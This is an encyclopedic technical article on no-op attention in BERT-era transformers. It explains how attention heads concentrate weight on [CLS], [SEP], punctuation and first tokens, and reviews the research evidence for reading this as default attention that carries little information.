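# No-op attention to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation in BERT-era transformers

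## BERT's special tokens and what an attention head computes

No-op attention is attention that a transformer language model places on a token from which it takes almost no information. The name comes from computing, where a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing. A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), and its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. In 2019, researchers found that many heads in BERT, a language model from Google, direct most of their attention to a few tokens with little meaning of their own: the period, the comma, and two markers, [CLS] and [SEP], that BERT's input format adds to the text. The leading explanation is that a head defaults to these tokens when its usual function does not apply.

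### The model and its input

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. Most later analyses of its attention use the smaller one, BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Each token is represented by a vector of 768 numbers, and every layer turns one set of these vectors into a new set. BERT is bidirectional, so a token can draw on tokens to its left and right, whereas a token in a GPT model can draw only on what came before it. BERT is small and old by current standards, though *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still describes it as the most widely used bidirectional encoder.

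Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with two tasks at once. In one of them, masked-word prediction, the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The procedure replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT's input doesn't show which of the ordinary-looking tokens it has to predict, so it has to keep a usable representation of all of them.

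The other task is next-sentence prediction. BERT receives two stretches of text and has to classify the second as the real continuation of the first or as a random passage from elsewhere in the corpus. Each occurs half the time. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, the first text has a man going to a store. The real continuation has him buying a gallon of milk, and the random one is about penguins. A pair goes into the model in this form:

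[CLS] text 1 [SEP] text 2 [SEP]

A single text gets one [CLS] at the start and one [SEP] at the end. Before the first layer, BERT builds each token's vector by adding three learned vectors, which represent the token's identity, its position, and whether it belongs to text 1 or text 2. The third vector marks the boundary between the texts even without [SEP].

Unlike ordinary vocabulary, [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input, and [CLS] always comes first. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) point out in *What Does BERT Look At?* that training never masks either token, so BERT never has to predict them from context. For example, the code in a textbook chapter, *The Dataset for Pretraining BERT*, skips both when it lists the tokens to predict.

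The next-sentence classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, and it reaches 97% to 98% accuracy. When engineers fine-tune BERT, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, they usually add a new classifier that takes the same vector as input. Neither of the two training tasks uses the final vector at a [SEP] position, so [SEP] can affect BERT's training score only if other tokens attend to it in some layer. Periods and commas are ordinary tokens that training can mask, but like [CLS] and [SEP], they appear in almost every stretch of text.

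### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the attention mechanism described here. The notation follows *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020). An attention head in a given layer takes a sequence of vectors x_1, …, x_n, one per token, and computes an output vector y_i for each token i.

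The head begins by making three shorter vectors from every x, each of 64 numbers in BERT-base. They are the query, the key and the value:

q(x) = xW_Q + b_Q

k(x) = xW_K + b_K

v(x) = xW_V + b_V

Each head has its own matrices W and bias vectors b, which BERT learned in training. The queries and keys only determine how much weight each token gets, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values.

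The head computes a score s_ij for how much token j counts for token i. It takes the dot product of i's query and j's key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, then divides by 8, the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores slow down learning. The score can be any positive or negative number, or zero.

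The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens in the input, including i. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by an output matrix W_O, which maps it from 64 numbers back to 768.

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so it makes no difference whether the head applies W_O to the total or to each value vector separately. Kobayashi and colleagues use this to write the whole computation in one line:

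y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

The transformed vector f(x_j) is what the head would output if token j had a weight of 1 and all the others had 0. It depends only on token j, so when fifty tokens attend to the same comma, the head uses the same f(x) for all of them, and only the weight differs. How much a token adds to the output depends on both its weight and the length of f(x), which varies between tokens.

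The 12 heads of a layer work side by side, and their outputs add up. (Vaswani and colleagues describe the heads' results as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large matrix, which comes to the same thing, since each head meets only its own slice of that matrix.) The layer then adds the sum to the vector that came in. This is the residual connection, a path that carries x_i past the attention computation unchanged. Last comes layer normalization, written LN:

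new x_i = LN(x_i + sum of the 12 head outputs for token i)

LN(u) = γ ⊙ (u − m(u)) / s(u) + β

Here m(u) is the mean of the 768 numbers in u and s(u) is their standard deviation. The vectors γ and β are learned, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Normalization keeps the vectors on a common scale from layer to layer. Each token's vector then passes separately through a small feed-forward network, and another residual connection and normalization complete the layer.

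A head does not need to copy a token to preserve it, because the residual connection already carries the token's vector forward. The head can leave that vector alone by adding a vector close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that the residual path carries much larger vectors than attention produces, so the incoming vector is usually the larger term in the sum. A no-op in this sense describes only one head, since the other eleven may still change the token and layer normalization rescales the result.

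"Attending to [SEP]" is also shorthand for attending to the vector at the [SEP] position. From the second layer on, that vector is the output of earlier layers, which may have mixed in information from other tokens. A head in layer 8 that attends to [SEP] may therefore also receive information from those tokens.

### Weights that sum to 1

Exponentials are always positive, so softmax gives every token a positive weight, and dividing by the total makes each token's weights sum to exactly 1. A head can distribute its attention in any proportion but cannot reduce the total, and this constraint is central to no-op attention.

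For example, suppose a BERT input consists of the three tokens [CLS], "rain" and [SEP], and that one head's transformed vectors for them are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), with two numbers each instead of 768. Suppose also that the query of "rain" matches none of the keys, so all three scores are equal.

| Scores for [CLS], "rain", [SEP] | Weights | Head's output for "rain" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (2, 2) |
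| −10, −10, −10 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (2, 2) |
| 0, 0, 5 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.987 | (2.98, 2.98) |

With equal scores, the head outputs the plain average of the three vectors. Lowering all the scores by the same amount changes nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. No set of scores means "none of these", so the head adds its mixture to the vector for "rain" whether or not the mixture is useful. In the last row, the score for [SEP] is much higher than the others, so the output is almost exactly the transformed vector of [SEP].

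The last row also points to a way around the constraint. If the transformed vector of [SEP] were close to (0, 0), the output would be too, and the head would leave "rain" nearly unchanged. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) gives the exact version as a lemma. When all of a head's weight lies on one token, the output is zero only if that token's value is zero. ("Attention sink" is the later, general name for a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of the token's meaning.) A head could in principle also reach zero by mixing vectors that cancel out, but they would have to cancel for every new text.

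An attention head needs large differences between scores to concentrate its weight on one token. In an input of 128 tokens, if 127 have equal scores, the remaining token's score must be about 9.4 higher for it to receive 99% of the weight. It cannot receive all of the weight, because the other weights never reach exactly zero. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) note in *Quantizable Transformers* that a softmax weight is exactly zero only when another token's score is infinitely higher.

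For at least one simple task, the constraint that softmax attention weights sum to one forces attention onto a fixed token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies artificial sequences with an opening token that carries no content, a single "trigger" token at a random position, and random content everywhere else. The model has to output the average of the content so far at the trigger and zero at every other position. Ran-Milo proved that any one-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must put nearly all its weight on the opening token at the positions where the answer is zero.

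The output at those positions must be zero, so a content token that received noticeable weight there would need a value close to zero. But the same value is used at the trigger, where the content has to show up in the average. The opening token carries no content, so its value can be zero without losing information.

Ran-Milo then removed the constraint that the weights sum to 1. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides positive ones by the number of tokens, so all the weights can be zero at once. A one-layer ReLU model solves the task perfectly with no attention on the opening token. In training experiments, the softmax models came to concentrate attention on that token, while the ReLU models did not. The proof is weaker for softmax models with several layers, where it guarantees this concentration in at least one layer and at one position. The theorem shows that a need to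 output nothing, together with weights that must sum to 1, can be enough to produce a preference for one token. It does not explain BERT's preference for [SEP] in particular, because the models it covers read from left to right and the task is invented.

### Reading an attention map

Researchers usually inspect a head by drawing its weights as an attention map. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) defines this map as a square array with one row and one column for each input token. The cell in row i and column j holds α_ij, the weight that token i gives to token j, and a darker cell means a larger weight. Each head produces one map per input, so BERT-base produces 144 maps for a single sentence.

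Each row of the attention map shows one token's attention and sums to 1, but column sums can vary. If a head spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each cell would hold about 0.008 and the map would be uniformly pale. If every token gave 0.9 of its attention to the first [SEP], that column would sum to about 115 and appear as a dark vertical stripe on an almost blank map. Such a stripe means that all the tokens attend to the same token, regardless of their own identity.

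A diagonal line just beside the main diagonal in an attention map comes from a head in which each token attends to its neighbor, and square blocks come from tokens that attend within their own sentence. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's maps into stripes, diagonals, a mix of the two, blocks, and maps with no fixed shape. They expected to find most of the linguistically interesting heads in the last group.

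Some papers draw the same numbers as lines. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) describes a version with the attending tokens on the left, the attended tokens on the right, and heavier lines for larger weights. A vertical stripe then appears as lines from all the tokens on the left to a single token on the right.

Attention maps are easy to overinterpret. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) warn in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, that published maps are often hand-picked examples and that one head's pattern gives an incomplete picture when further layers transform its output. A map also shows only the weights. Token j adds α_ij f(x_j) to token i, and a dark stripe does not show the length of the vector f(x_j).

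## How much attention goes to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation

A single attention map may be unusual, so two research groups in 2019 examined BERT's attention over many inputs. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens each. Each segment contained two consecutive paragraphs in BERT's two-text format, with no words masked. For each of the 144 heads, they calculated the average share of attention going to [CLS], to the two [SEP] tokens together, and to periods and commas together.

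In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. Most segments were 128 tokens long, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the two [SEP] tokens 1/64 of it. The measured share was more than 32 times as large.

Heads in early layers attend heavily to [CLS], attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and heads in the last layers attend heavily to periods and commas. Attention is even more concentrated when the attending token is itself a [SEP], with more than 90% going to itself and the other [SEP].

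The figures for punctuation need a different baseline, because the number of periods and commas varies between paragraphs. If 12 of 128 tokens are periods or commas, uniform attention would give them 9%. A head that gives them half of its attention favors them about fivefold, a much weaker preference than the same share for [SEP] would be.

Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, instead put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five heads in the first six layers put more than half on the next token. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no single word gets more than about 10%.

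Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in uncased BERT, which converts all text to lower case. They concluded that the pattern has a systematic cause and is not an accident of one training run. We can't identify the cause from this comparison, since both versions share an architecture and a training method.

"What Does BERT Look At?" suggests a reason BERT might treat [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas differently from other tokens. [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and training never masks them, while periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". But frequency alone would also predict heavy attention to "the", so something else must distinguish punctuation from a common word.

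### Five patterns in fine-tuned models

Kovaleva and colleagues studied fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. They sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into their five patterns, which range from vertical stripes to "heterogeneous" maps with no fixed shape. Vertical stripes made up 30% of this sample. They then trained an image classifier on the labelled maps, where it reached an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would mean no errors), and applied it to up to 1,000 examples per task.

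The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% for MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, to 61% for QQP, which involves detecting duplicate questions. Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds on the share of heads that could capture linguistic structure beyond neighboring tokens and separators, because a map without a fixed shape may still capture no such structure. Rogers and colleagues later summarized the result as less than 50% of heads, but the figure for QQP is higher.

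The classifier detects stripes but doesn't identify the tokens that cause them, so Kovaleva and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and the special tokens. The stripes came almost entirely from [CLS] and [SEP], though the researchers had expected some to fall on words that mattered for the task, such as "not". On every task, [CLS] was stronger in earlier layers and [SEP] in later ones. Some heads did attend more to nouns, direct objects or negation words after fine-tuning, but the weights were negligible next to those of the special tokens. The study did not measure attention to periods and commas, so this result does not conflict with the late-layer attention to punctuation that Clark and colleagues found.

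[SEP] scored higher in SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, than in the other tasks. This is because Kovaleva and colleagues kept only the highest score when a token type occurred more than once in an input. SST-2 inputs contain one sentence and therefore one [SEP], while inputs for the other tasks contain two [SEP] tokens. A head that divides its attention between two [SEP] tokens scores lower than a head that gives the same total to one.

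The choice of score also affects several later comparisons. The table shows a hypothetical head that gives 60% of its attention to [SEP] in a 128-token input.

| Score | One [SEP] with 0.6 | Two [SEP] tokens with 0.3 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the token type | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Highest single token | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total divided by number of occurrences | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Highest single token, relative to an even share | 77 times | 38 times |

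Kovaleva and colleagues also compared each head's attention maps before and after fine-tuning. On every task except QQP, the last two layers changed most. Fine-tuning raised scores by an average of 35.9 points. Starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones gave worse results on all seven tasks. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 61.0% from random weights and 78.6% from pretrained ones. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the stripes generally come from pretraining, BERT's original training on masked words and sentence pairs, rather than from reasoning about a particular task.

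In another experiment, they took 473 short sentences in which annotators had marked semantic links, such as between "agitated" and the person who is agitated, and looked for heads in pretrained BERT that attended to the linked words. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209 on those words. These weights were exceptionally high for a meaningful relation, but the average head in the middle layers gives [SEP] more than twice as much.

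### GPT-2 and the first token

GPT-2 has no [SEP], and its input does not begin with a special token. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov measured attention in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads like BERT-base, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, whatever the word. In some heads the share was over 97%, while most heads in the initial layers gave the first token little attention. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention", because tokens seemed to attend to the first position by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant, and they excluded it from their other analyses.

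The 57% is less extreme than it looks because GPT-2 reads from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, the second can attend to two tokens, and so on. In a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average length in this corpus, evenly spread attention would give the first token 14%, and the measured share is about four times that. BERT's preference for [SEP] is much stronger by this standard, partly because the Wikipedia segments are longer and an even share shrinks as the text grows.

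Researchers later found the same pattern in larger models. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that the first token gets 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium on a corpus of web pages. Across every combination of attending token and head, it is the most attended token in 76% of cases. In Meta's Llama models, this second figure reaches 98%. The pattern can occur without a special marker at the start of the input, since GPT-2 inputs lack the one that Llama inputs have.

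Kaul and colleagues suspected that the first token receives the most attention because it is the only one that all the others can attend to. They trained a small GPT-2 in which the first ten tokens were visible from every position. The fifth token now dominated, so attention can evidently still concentrate on one of several equally visible tokens. In BERT every token is visible to every other, so visibility cannot explain why [SEP] in particular receives so much attention.

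### A BERT model for program code

In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that [CLS] and [SEP] received less attention in code than in English. They trained a BERT-base model from scratch on Java code with all comments removed, and compared its attention with Clark and colleagues' results for English. Scores for [CLS] and [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10 across the layers, compared with 0 to 0.6 in English. [SEP] scored higher than [CLS] in every layer, whereas the early layers in English favored [CLS]. Most attention went to identifiers (the names of variables, functions and classes) and to code punctuation such as semicolons, commas and braces.

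Different counting methods may explain part of the gap but cannot explain all of it. Clark and colleagues added up the attention to both [SEP] tokens, whereas Sharma and colleagues divided each special token's total by its number of occurrences. If the Java inputs also had two [SEP] tokens, this division halved their [SEP] score. Halving the English [SEP] score of 0.6 would give 0.3, which is still three times the highest Java score. [CLS] occurs only once per input, so its score would not change.

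It does affect the comparison with identifiers, which scored between 30% and 45% in most layers. If each identifier received 30% on average, four of them would total 120%, so the identifier score must be a total for the whole group. Comparing it with a per-token score for [SEP] exaggerates the contrast. Sharma and colleagues suggest that identifiers and code punctuation score high because they are so frequent. If identifiers made up a third of the tokens, attention spread evenly across all tokens would give them 33%.

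The remaining difference must come from the input or the training. Java functions are full of recurring punctuation, and braces or semicolons could serve the same purpose as [SEP] in English. In the last layer of the Java model, code punctuation receives more attention than any other group, much as periods and commas do in English BERT. Code input does not prevent the pattern in other models. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) confirmed their explanation of the first-token preference on code as well as on ordinary and mathematical text. However, their result concerns how GPT-2 processes code, whereas the Java model was trained only on code.

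The amount of training is another possible cause. Sharma and colleagues trained their model on about 165,000 code samples for four days on a single graphics processor. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that large language models develop attention sinks only after sufficient training on enough data. The Java model reached 87% accuracy on masked tokens and 95% on next-sentence prediction, so it was not obviously undertrained. Still, it differs from English BERT in language, amount of data and scoring method. Training an English BERT on an equally small corpus, with both models scored the same way, would help separate these causes.

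### RoBERTa and later encoders

*On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) lists heads in which a few tokens have attention values clearly separate from those of all other tokens. In pretrained BERT, these tokens are [SEP] and [CLS], and the list contains only two heads, one in layer 3 and one in layer 5. Far more heads favor [SEP], but a head is listed only if the values form a separate cluster in the distribution, however high their average. In pretrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with longer pretraining, the tokens include punctuation and the start and end markers that RoBERTa uses in place of [CLS] and [SEP].

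*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) adds indirect evidence from outlier dimensions, the few coordinates of the hidden vectors whose values are far larger than the rest. In both RoBERTa-base and BERT, the size of these values correlates with vertical attention in a way that the size of random coordinates does not. The contrast remains when the special tokens are left out. RoBERTa evidently has the same kind of stripes, but neither result provides a figure comparable to BERT's 50% for [SEP].

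*What are you sinking?* (2025) gives percentages only for the first layer, where attention sinks account for 32% of attention in BERT-base and 28% in XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Left-to-right models typically reach 80% to 90%. The study concludes that bidirectional models have two reference points where left-to-right models have one, which would fit BERT's division of attention between [CLS] and [SEP]. But the first-layer figures are a poor measure of how strongly BERT prefers these tokens, since attention to [SEP] becomes high only in layer 5.

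The pattern also appears in BERT models fine-tuned to represent each sentence as one vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Zong, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *JTCSE*, plotted attention maps for five such models: SimCSE, ESimCSE, DiffCSE, InfoCSE and SNCSE. In the deep layers, the models attended mainly to [SEP] or the final punctuation mark and little to [CLS]. The maps show only one example sentence, so the evidence is thin, but it agrees with Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that the stripes remain after fine-tuning.

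Zong and colleagues consider low attention to [CLS] in the last layer a defect, because these models use the final [CLS] vector to represent the sentence. But that vector depends on the attention [CLS] gives in the last layer, not on the attention it receives there. Clark and colleagues measured the attention [CLS] gives in the last layer of pretrained BERT and found it very broad, about as broad as an even spread over 49 tokens. The final [CLS] vector can therefore draw on the whole text even if other tokens give [CLS] little attention in that layer.

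*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens and alternates between local and global attention. In a local layer, a token can attend only to nearby tokens, so in a long text most tokens cannot attend to a marker at the start or end. BERT's pattern could continue unchanged only in the global layers. Heads in the local layers would need a nearby default target, perhaps a comma, or would have none. Nobody appears to have published attention shares for ModernBERT that would show which happens.

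### Masked diffusion language models

The closest large relatives of BERT today are masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in a row of mask tokens over many steps, with attention in both directions throughout. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, examined three of these models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They counted a token as a sink if the average attention it received exceeded that of the other tokens by a set margin, chosen to exclude at least 96% of tokens.

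All three models had sinks, but the sinks often moved or disappeared from one step to the next. The details varied with the model:

- LLaDA-8B learned bidirectional attention from scratch, as BERT did. Its sinks form on periods, commas, whitespace and end-of-sequence markers.
- Dream-7B started from the weights of a left-to-right model. Its sinks depend mainly on position and often move from right to left as the text fills in, regardless of which tokens they fall on.
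- MMaDA-8B, which also handles images, builds on LLaDA. It has fewer sinks, and these mostly stay in place.

LLaDA's preference for punctuation and end markers resembles BERT's. Rulli and colleagues attribute Dream's different behavior to its origin as a left-to-right model. MMaDA complicates this explanation because it descends from LLaDA but behaves differently from it.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, confirmed that the favored positions shift between steps and layers. They also found that these positions receive a smaller share of attention in LLaDA and Dream than the first token does in Llama and Qwen, two families of left-to-right models. They averaged attention over all heads in a layer before looking for favored tokens, which lowers the measured share wherever heads in the same layer favor different tokens.

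They then counted which tokens the models favored. Line breaks made up 61% of the cases, end-of-text markers 29%, mask tokens 2% and commas 1%. These are shares of the favored tokens, not of attention. The word "the" made up only 0.24%, although it is one of the most common words in English, so high frequency alone is not enough to attract attention in these models either.

### BERT's pattern as an attention sink

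The term "attention sink" dates from 2023, when researchers described how large left-to-right models concentrate attention on the first token. Su and colleagues also apply the term to BERT and RoBERTa, and they reproduce Clark and colleagues' chart to illustrate sinks in BERT. They define a sink as a token that receives an extremely large share of attention and carries little information.

For the first property, they give a numerical test that compares the total attention a token receives with the average over all tokens. The cutoff is adjustable, and their example is 1,000 times the average. No token in Clark and colleagues' 128-token segments could reach that cutoff. The attention weights each token assigns sum to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1 and no token can receive more than 128. If two [SEP] tokens split half of all attention equally, each receives 32 times the average.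 BERT's separators therefore count as sinks only with a much lower cutoff suited to short inputs.

The second property is harder to establish, because attention weights alone do not show how much information a head takes from a token. Su and colleagues still require it, so they do not count a token as a sink if it receives a lot of attention but also contributes a lot of information.

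## Clark et al.'s case for the no-op reading

Attention weights show that BERT's heads favor [SEP], but not whether that attention carries useful information. Clark et al. considered two explanations. [SEP] might gather a summary of its text segment, which other tokens then read by attending to it. Or it might be a default target that a head attends to when its own function does not apply, in which case the attention would carry almost no information.

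*Deconstructing BERT* (Vig, 2019) had already raised the idea of a summary. Vig used a visualization tool to inspect BERT's attention on two sentences and picked out six patterns. In one, most of the attention went to [CLS] or [SEP], and Vig suggested that this might "propagate sentence-level state to the individual tokens". Vig called all six patterns preliminary and compared such pictures to Rorschach tests, the inkblots in which people tend to see what they expect.

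[SEP] could plausibly hold a summary of the segment it closes. BERT never has to predict [SEP], so its vector could hold other information, and next-sentence prediction needs information about whole segments. For [SEP] to work this way, its vector would have to take in information from the segment's words, and that information would then have to affect the tokens that attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues' evidence bears on both steps.

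Clark and colleagues "argue" in their introduction that BERT uses [SEP] as a "no-op", but where they present the evidence they only "speculate" that it might. A year later, Rogers and colleagues reported the idea as a hypothesis and wrote that the functions of special tokens are "not yet well understood". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of how language models learn a new arithmetic rule from examples, called the no-op reading of attention sinks a common interpretation, citing Clark and colleagues among others.

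The two explanations can both be true of one model. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* contrasts nearly the same pair, under the names "adaptive NOP" and "broadcast", in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Sinks with very short value vectors appear mostly in early and middle layers, and sinks that add a substantial shared vector to many tokens appear in deeper layers of the same model. In the broadcast heads, replacing the sink's value with its value from a different image changed little. A sink can therefore affect other tokens by adding a nearly fixed vector that does not summarize the input. Clark and colleagues did not consider this possibility for [SEP].

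### What [SEP] attends to

[SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the idea that it summarizes a segment, since a token that did so would be expected to attend broadly to the segment's words. [CLS], by comparison, attends broadly in the last layer, which Clark and colleagues take as a sign that it is gathering information from the whole input for next-sentence prediction.

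The no-op explanation accounts for this. [SEP] has no related verb, noun or antecedent for a specialized head to attend to, so most heads have no function there and default to [SEP], as they would for any other token where their function doesn't apply.

This is good evidence that [SEP] does not keep gathering information in layer after layer, but weaker evidence against a summary of any kind. Because the residual connection carries each vector forward, [SEP] could collect information in the first few layers and keep it without attending to the words later. A high average can also hide exceptions. If eleven heads in a layer gave all of [SEP]'s attention to the [SEP] tokens and the twelfth gave all of it to the words, the average would be 92%, and the twelfth head could still build a summary.

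Another difficulty is that the 90% figure measures attention weight, and the no-op explanation itself implies that attention to [SEP] brings in little. Suppose the transformed vectors of the [SEP] tokens have length 1 and those of the words have length 10. A [SEP] token that puts 90% of its attention on [SEP] tokens and 10% on words would receive a vector of length at most 0.9 from the [SEP] tokens and up to 1 from the words. If the no-op explanation is right, the 10% could matter more than the 90%.

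### How specialized heads use [SEP]

If the no-op explanation is correct, a head with a known function should attend to [SEP] when that function does not apply and to something else when it does.

To find these heads, Clark and colleagues used Wall Street Journal articles annotated with the grammatical links between words. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction and checked it against the annotations. In head 8-10, the tenth head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, as "strawberries" would to "bought" in "bought fresh strawberries". The head picks the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. Non-nouns, which have no such verb, mostly attend to [SEP] in this head.

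The 86.8% measures how well head 8-10 performs its function, not how consistently it defaults to [SEP]. It covers only direct objects, and Clark and colleagues ignored attention to [SEP] and [CLS] when they picked the most-attended word. A direct object with 80% of its attention on [SEP] and 15% on its verb would still count as a success. But Clark and colleagues also report that leaving out the two special tokens makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads, so in most specialized heads the right word usually gets more attention than [SEP] when there is one to find, as the no-op explanation predicts.

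The evidence for the other half of the prediction is qualitative. Clark and colleagues show example attention maps and describe the pattern in head 8-10, but they don't report how much attention non-nouns pay to [SEP]. The map for head 9-6, in which prepositions attend to their objects, omits [SEP] to keep the drawing readable. Their description of head 8-10 also leaves out nouns that are not direct objects, such as "rain" in "the rain stopped". If these nouns also attend to [SEP], the head is responding to whether its function applies, but if they attend to a nearby verb, it may be responding only to part of speech. Measuring the average attention to [SEP] from objects, other nouns and non-nouns, for every specialized head, would settle this.

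Later work provides such numbers for small models trained on artificial tasks. In one experiment from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, a single head had to change some tokens and leave others alone, and it could use a token with no content as a default target. The tokens it had to leave alone gave this default token 99.3% of their attention, while those it had to change gave it 1.2%. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes the same division in a model that has to copy an earlier token after certain trigger tokens. The head copies at the triggers and is "dormant" elsewhere, attending to the start token.

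*Function Induction and Task Generalization* found that in a full-scale language model, many of the heads responsible for the model's new arithmetic rule attend to the start-of-text token, mostly at positions that play no causal part in the task. This evidence also comes from inspecting attention maps, but it is closer to the original claim about head 8-10 than the evidence from artificial tasks, because the heads have a known function in a model trained on ordinary text.

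The behavior of head 8-10 shows when tokens attend to [SEP] but not what they receive from it. Even a precise measurement of this behavior would therefore not rule out that [SEP] provides a summary of the segment. A word with no verb to attend to might usefully receive that general information instead.

### The gradient test

Clark and colleagues used gradients to test whether attention to [SEP] affects BERT's predictions. BERT is trained to reduce its loss, which here measures how badly it predicts masked words. The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. This rate should be substantial if tokens get a useful summary from [SEP], and close to zero if [SEP] is a no-op target.

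Clark and colleagues computed the size of the gradient for every attention weight and averaged the results by layer for [SEP], for periods and commas, and for all other tokens. From layer 5 onward, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] are very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

The gradient has a simple form. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token i, y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j). It is a vector that points in the direction in which a change to the head's output would raise the loss fastest. Since y_i changes by f(x_j) for each unit of weight on token j,

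∂L/∂α_ij = g_i · f(x_j)

In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same result for a single head. They use the value vector instead of f(x_j) because they place the output matrix outside the head. The dot product of g_i and f(x_j) is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is small if f(x_j) is short or if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

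The gradient is also small if g_i is short, meaning the head's output for token i hardly matters. But g_i is the same for every token that i attends to, so a short g_i would shrink the gradients for words and punctuation too. Comparing [SEP] with other tokens in the same layer controls for this.

The no-op explanation requires f(x_j) to be short. If f(x_j) is long but perpendicular to g_i, the head adds something to token i, but with no immediate effect on the loss. For example, layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers, so a head that added 5 to all of them would add a long vector but change nothing downstream.

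Clark and colleagues used only the masked-word loss, so their test would miss any information from [SEP] that mattered only for next-sentence prediction. A summary of each segment, for example, would be most useful for that task. Repeating the calculation with the next-sentence loss would test for such information.

The gradient also measures the effect on the loss per unit of attention weight, and [SEP] receives a lot of weight. Suppose a token gives [SEP] a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.05, and gives some word a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 1. The gradient for [SEP] is 20 times smaller, but multiplying each gradient by its weight gives 0.03 for [SEP] and 0.01 for the word. By this estimate, [SEP] contributes three times as much to the loss as the word. A small gradient shows that a small change in attention to [SEP] has little effect, but the gradient must be very small for the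 total attention to [SEP] to have little effect too.

Large changes raise another problem, because a gradient describes only how the output responds near the current value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Clark and colleagues cite this paper for their method, but they used the plain gradient, which the paper proposes replacing with integrated gradients. This method adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual input, so it also captures changes that happen before the function becomes flat.

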